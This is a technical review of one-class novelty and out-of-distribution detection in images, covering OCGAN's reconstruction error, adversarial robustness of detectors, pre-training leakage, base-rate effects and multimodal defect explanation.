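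### Can it still rebuild the known class?

A detector also needs low errors on known images. Forcing every code to produce an 8 doesn't help if the decoder turns an input 8 into a different 8, because the errors for known and novel images would then overlap.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2020) argue in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* that the tanh bound causes this problem. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, turning 2 into 0.964 and 3 into 0.995, so two images that were clearly apart before the tanh can end up with nearly the same code. This makes it harder for the decoder to rebuild both accurately. Their method has no tanh and relies on a latent discriminator to keep the codes inside the box.

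To test the bound, Park and colleagues trained a reduced version of their model on CIFAR10 with and without tanh. They describe the tanh version as equivalent to OCGAN without the classifier and the search. With pixel error as the score, the bound made almost no difference (an AUROC of 0.6323 with it and 0.6321 without). With two scores that compare image features instead of pixels, it lowered the AUROC by 2 to 3 points. The bound therefore seems to do some harm, but this experiment gives no reason to think that removing it would have improved OCGAN's results with pixel error.

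### Does pixel error track the class?

Even with perfect coverage and good reconstructions, the method works only if a change of class produces a larger error than ordinary variation within the class. Pixel error often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose an image has a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. If the decoder redraws the stroke one pixel to the side, the squared error is 40, because 20 pixels are missing and 20 are in the wrong place. Turning a 3 into an 8 by adding two 10-pixel strokes produces a squared error of only 20, so the shifted stroke is scored as twice as novel even though its digit hasn't changed.

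Reconstruction error works even less well on photographs, because the background and lighting also contribute to it. On CIFAR10, the variational autoencoder in the OCGAN comparison scored 0.386 for both cars and trucks, well below guessing. When a car was paired with a novel image, the model rated the novel image as more familiar about 61% of the time. One likely reason is that an image with a lot of plain sky or water is easy to reconstruct whatever it shows, while a car has many sharp edges that are harder to reconstruct.

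The strongest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who kept their trained model fixed and changed only the score. Their alternative scores compare the features of the original and rebuilt images in the last hidden layer of the visual discriminator. On CIFAR10, pixel error gave an AUROC of 0.635, the sum of absolute feature differences gave 0.712, and a score based on the angle between the feature vectors gave 0.741. The rebuilt images were the same in each case, so pixel error discarded much information about the class.

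The same change matters much less on digits. With the angle-based score, Park and colleagues reached 0.975 on MNIST, the same as OCGAN. MNIST digits are centred on an empty background, so most of the difference between two images comes from the shape of the digit.

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang had already acknowledged a similar limit to their own results. They noted that objects in CIFAR10 are not aligned and appear in very different settings, and concluded that OCGAN works best when an image contains a single concept, as in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and COIL100. They left natural images with more complex structure to future work.

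## How the claims have held up, 2021–2026

In their January 2021 survey, Perera and colleagues sort one-class methods by training data, features and classifier. The training data may be the known class alone, or the known class with either unlabelled images or a labelled reference dataset. The features may be hand-designed, statistical or learned by a deep network. The classifier may be statistical, deep or "representation-based", meaning it scores an image by how well a model of the known class represents it. OCGAN is in this last group. Of the 22 methods in the survey's summary table, 19 learn from the known class alone. The exceptions are DOC, OC-CNN and a metric-learning method from 2018.

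In their survey, Perera and colleagues conclude that existing methods do very well on simple datasets such as MNIST and COIL100 but "fail to generalize well" to complex ones such as CIFAR10. OCGAN fits this description, with an AUROC of 0.975 on MNIST and 0.657 on CIFAR10. The survey has no common table of results, so its conclusion rests on scores from papers with different set-ups. OCGAN's score on Fashion-MNIST, for example, is 0.924 in its own paper and 0.878 in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022). Such differences are much too small to explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR10. But the conclusion was already out of date when the survey appeared, because PANDA had reached 0.962 on CIFAR10 a few months earlier using features pre-trained on ImageNet.

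The survey also lists open problems. One is handling adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. Others are coping with a change of image domain, such as a new camera or a different hospital, and explaining why a detector rejected an image.

### Deliberately altered images

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) studied adversarial attacks on novelty detectors in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*. Their main test uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. The attacker knows the network and changes each pixel by at most about 10% of the brightness range on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR10. The changes raise the reconstruction error of known images and lower that of novel ones.

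The table shows average AUROCs for an ordinary autoencoder. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured products with and without defects. Adversarial training, a common defence, adds attacked images to the training data.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD, no defence | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training and PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
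| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 |

An AUROC of 0.051 means that in about 95% of pairs of one known and one novel digit, the known digit gets the higher novelty score. Perera and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case, which is true of a detector that has learned nothing, but an attacker can push the AUROC lower by reversing the ranking. Inverting the novelty score would not solve the problem, because the detector would then rank unaltered images backwards and the attacker could make the opposite changes.

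The defence, Principal Latent Space (PrincipaLS), uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The encoder turns an image into a 4-by-4 grid with a long vector at each of the 16 positions. PrincipaLS replaces each vector with a mean vector plus a multiple of one learned direction, which leaves one number per position. It then approximates this grid of 16 numbers by a mean grid plus a combination of eight learned grids. The decoder therefore receives a code determined by only eight numbers.

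All the components come from the known class, and training updates them as running averages. An attacker can still influence the eight numbers, but PrincipaLS discards any disturbance in other directions. On MNIST, the first projection raised the AUROC under attack from 0.357 to 0.566, and the second raised it to 0.706.

Like OCGAN, PrincipaLS is designed to make every reconstructed image look like the known class. It restricts the codes directly, but neither this nor OCGAN's training guarantees what the decoder will produce from them.

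Such severe compression is possible because a novelty detector only needs to retain information about one class. When Lo and colleagues put the same module into an ordinary CIFAR10 classifier, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 36%, compared with 83% with adversarial training alone. In the novelty detector, PrincipaLS slightly improved the results on unaltered images, from 0.964 to 0.973 on MNIST.

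The recovery on MNIST is substantial, but the AUROC on CIFAR10 is still 0.246, which is worse than random scoring and means that about three-quarters of pairs of a normal and a novel image are ranked in the wrong order. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed around PrincipaLS, and neither reduced performance more than the ordinary attack. That is encouraging, though someone may find a better attack.

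The benefit also depends on which images an attacker can alter. For a phone, the more realistic threat is arguably an attack that alters only novel images, because a stranger holding a stolen phone controls only their own picture. When Lo and colleagues tested this kind of attack, PrincipaLS scored worse than the undefended autoencoder on MNIST (0.881 against 0.939) but better on CIFAR10 (0.407 against 0.332). They explain that adversarial training can use only images of the known class, so it prepares a detector poorly for altered novel images.

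Lo and colleagues tested seven detectors, but not OCGAN. The one most similar to OCGAN was GPND, which also trains one discriminator on codes and another on images. PGD attacks lowered GPND's AUROC on MNIST from 0.946 to 0.128, and the PrincipaLS defense raised it to 0.741. OCGAN may well have the same weakness.

### Progress on CIFAR10

Some of the progress on CIFAR10 came from creating several labels out of one class. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) rotate or otherwise transform each training image and train a network to identify the transformation. With several labels, the network can no longer minimize the cross-entropy by always giving the same answer. To recognize that a car is upside down, it has to learn something about where the wheels and roof belong.

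At test time, the method applies every transformation Tᵢ to the new image x and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct answers:

s(x) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(Tᵢ(x))

A network trained to predict the orientation of cars will often misjudge that of a frog, so an image counts as novel if the network's probabilities for the correct orientations add up to a low total. This approach is called self-supervised learning because the labels come from the images themselves. *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* (2020) improved on the approach's CIFAR10 results by using distances between features instead of probabilities.

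CSI, a later self-supervised method, reached an AUROC of 0.943. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) reached 0.938 without learning its features from the known class. The two methods were each best on five of the ten classes. PANDA also used pre-trained features and reached 0.962, so both approaches overcame most of the difficulty that the survey describes.

Pre-trained features have also done well on product defects. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.9955 on MVTec-AD with features from DINOv2, a large image network. Lo and colleagues' small autoencoder scored 0.667 on the same dataset, though using images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Across the pre-trained networks compared in the Dinomaly2 study, accuracy on ImageNet correlated closely with success at detecting defects (R² = 0.91). A network pre-trained by reconstructing pixels reached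 only 0.953, which fits the earlier evidence that pixel error captures little about what an image shows.

### Are the test classes still novel?

These results support DOC's premise that features learned from other data can help recognize a single class. They give less support to its training method, since PANDA did not use the reference dataset during one-class training and CSI learned good features without outside data.

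Pre-training also changes what the CIFAR10 test measures, as it did for DOC on Caltech 256. According to *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022), ImageNet includes all the CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 classes. A detector trained on cats may therefore be tested on dogs as a novel class even though the network that computes its features was pre-trained on images of dogs.

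The problem is larger for CLIP, a network trained to match hundreds of millions of internet images with their captions. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) used CLIP as a detector by comparing each image with the names of the known classes and with the phrase "a photo of something". In one test on 30 ImageNet classes, with volcanoes as the novel class and the other 29 known, CLIP scored 0.996 and Deep SVDD 0.513. CLIP had very probably seen many captioned volcanoes during training. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this "OOD information leakage" and recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

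However, including a class in pre-training doesn't always make it easy for a detector. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) found that its detectors did worse on cranes and jeeps, which were both in the encoder's pre-training data, than on CIFAR10 classes. Leakage therefore can't fully explain high scores, but a high score on everyday objects is still weak evidence of how well a detector will do on objects absent from the pre-training data.

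Harder tests support this caution. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the usual benchmarks had levelled off near the maximum, but CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on three new benchmarks. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on a task involving almonds.

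*SABRE* (2026) reports that MCM, a CLIP-based detector, had an AUROC of 0.977 when the novel images came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but 0.312 on images of human tissue. Even without an adversarial attack, MCM tended to rate ordinary tissue as more unusual than the real outliers. Detectors that measure how close an image's features are to the training data did much better on tissue, so part of the problem was MCM's score, not the features.

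### When novel inputs are rare

A detector with a fairly measured AUROC of 0.96 can still be almost useless in practice. For example, a detector that catches 90% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 10% of known ones has an AUROC of about 0.965 if its scores for novel and known inputs follow bell curves of equal width. This is close to PANDA's result on CIFAR10.

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 known inputs, so only 90 of its 10,080 alarms (0.9%) are correct. For half its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, it could flag only about 0.09% of known inputs.

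This problem doesn't show up in the usual tests because novel inputs are so common in them. In Lo and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests, where half of the images are novel, 90% of the alarms from the same detector, with the same AUROC, would be correct. In the standard one-versus-rest test, with nine novel images for every known one, almost 99% would be correct.

### What do the detectors measure?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that most detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or makes a classifier uncertain, not whether it came from a different distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs as the novel class. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector using distances between features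 scored 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Their argument is mainly about classifiers with several known classes, but it applies at least as strongly to classifiers with only one, unless pre-training or self-supervised learning supplies the missing differences.

Larger networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both the known images and the novel ones, though a real detector would not have the novel images. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on novel classes similar to ImageNet's. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

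They also argue that a perfect model of the known data would not be enough, using an example in which each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the known inputs rates numbers as more novel the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A rule that rates larger numbers as more novel reaches 0.921, although it describes the known inputs badly.

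But if the novel inputs were centred on −2, that rule would score only 0.079, while the model of the known inputs would still score 0.855. The best detector therefore depends on what the novel inputs look like. When nobody knows that in advance, modelling the known class is a reasonable choice, though it loses some accuracy.

Detectors that learn from examples of out-of-distribution inputs can learn to recognize a particular dataset rather than novelty in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on half of one out-of-distribution dataset and tested them on the other half. With CIFAR100 as the known data, a linear detector scored 0.945. When they fitted it on other out-of-distribution datasets, its score on the same test images fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a baseline that used no out-of-distribution data. Most of the apparent gain therefore came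 from recognizing the dataset. With ImageNet as the known data, the drop was smaller, from 0.989 to 0.917, and the detector still beat the baseline's 0.891.

One-versus-rest tests largely avoid this shortcut because the known and novel images come from the same collection. DOC's abnormal-object test does not avoid it, because its normal and abnormal images come from different sources.

Some poor results come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which presents its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues, describes a benchmark that included a training class among the images labeled out-of-distribution. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The correction weakens conclusions drawn from that benchmark but doesn't answer the objection about cats and dogs.

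Other researchers have tried to fix the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that supervised training on images from a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, discards the information that identifies the domain. It recommends features that preserve this information so that a detector can detect images from other domains. In their survey, Perera and colleagues had instead called for a one-class method that keeps working when the domain changes.

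Detecting a new domain does not solve the problem of detecting novel classes within a familiar one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) improves detection of both, but novel classes in a familiar domain remain difficult to detect. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, one common score accepted 65% to 74% of images from such classes.

### Finding and explaining defects

*Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2025), on which Patel is the fourth of five authors, takes up the survey's call for explanations. Its system, Anomaly-OV, inspects an image and describes any defect in words. It is "zero-shot" in that it needs no training images of the object it inspects. But it learns from labelled normal and defective examples of other objects, so it drops the one-class assumption that no abnormal examples are available.

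Anomaly-OV divides an image into small patches and computes a feature v for each. It also combines a summary of the whole image with two learned vectors to produce a description of abnormality, d⁺, and one of normality, d⁻. The weight of a patch is

m = exp(cos(d⁺, v)/τ) / [exp(cos(d⁺, v)/τ) + exp(cos(d⁻, v)/τ)]

where cos measures the similarity of two vectors and τ controls how sharply the weight responds to a difference. With τ = 0.1 and similarities of 0.3 to abnormality and 0.2 to normality, the weight is 0.73. The system uses the heavily weighted patches to compute an anomaly score. It also passes them to a language model, with a note that they are highly, moderately or slightly suspicious.

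Xu and colleagues assembled a training set, Anomaly-Instruct-125k, which includes 72,000 images from the web. On nine industrial and medical benchmarks, Anomaly-OV had an average AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.853 for the best earlier method, and it ranked first on six. Much of the gain came from the additional data. Without the web images, its AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 0.940 to 0.885, below several earlier methods. Removing the image summary lowered it only to 0.928.

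To test written answers, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 761 normal and 1,000 defective images. Anomaly-OV correctly said whether there was a defect 79% of the time, compared with 70% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 76% for Qwen2-VL-7B, the best of the other general models. Always answering "yes" would be right 57% of the time. GPT-4o's accounts of causes and prevention got a higher average grade than Anomaly-OV's, 6.89 against 6.34, but the grader was GPT-4, and GPT-4o had helped to write the reference answers. Newer models have since superseded all the general models tested, so the comparison doesn't show whether a specialised system still has an advantage.
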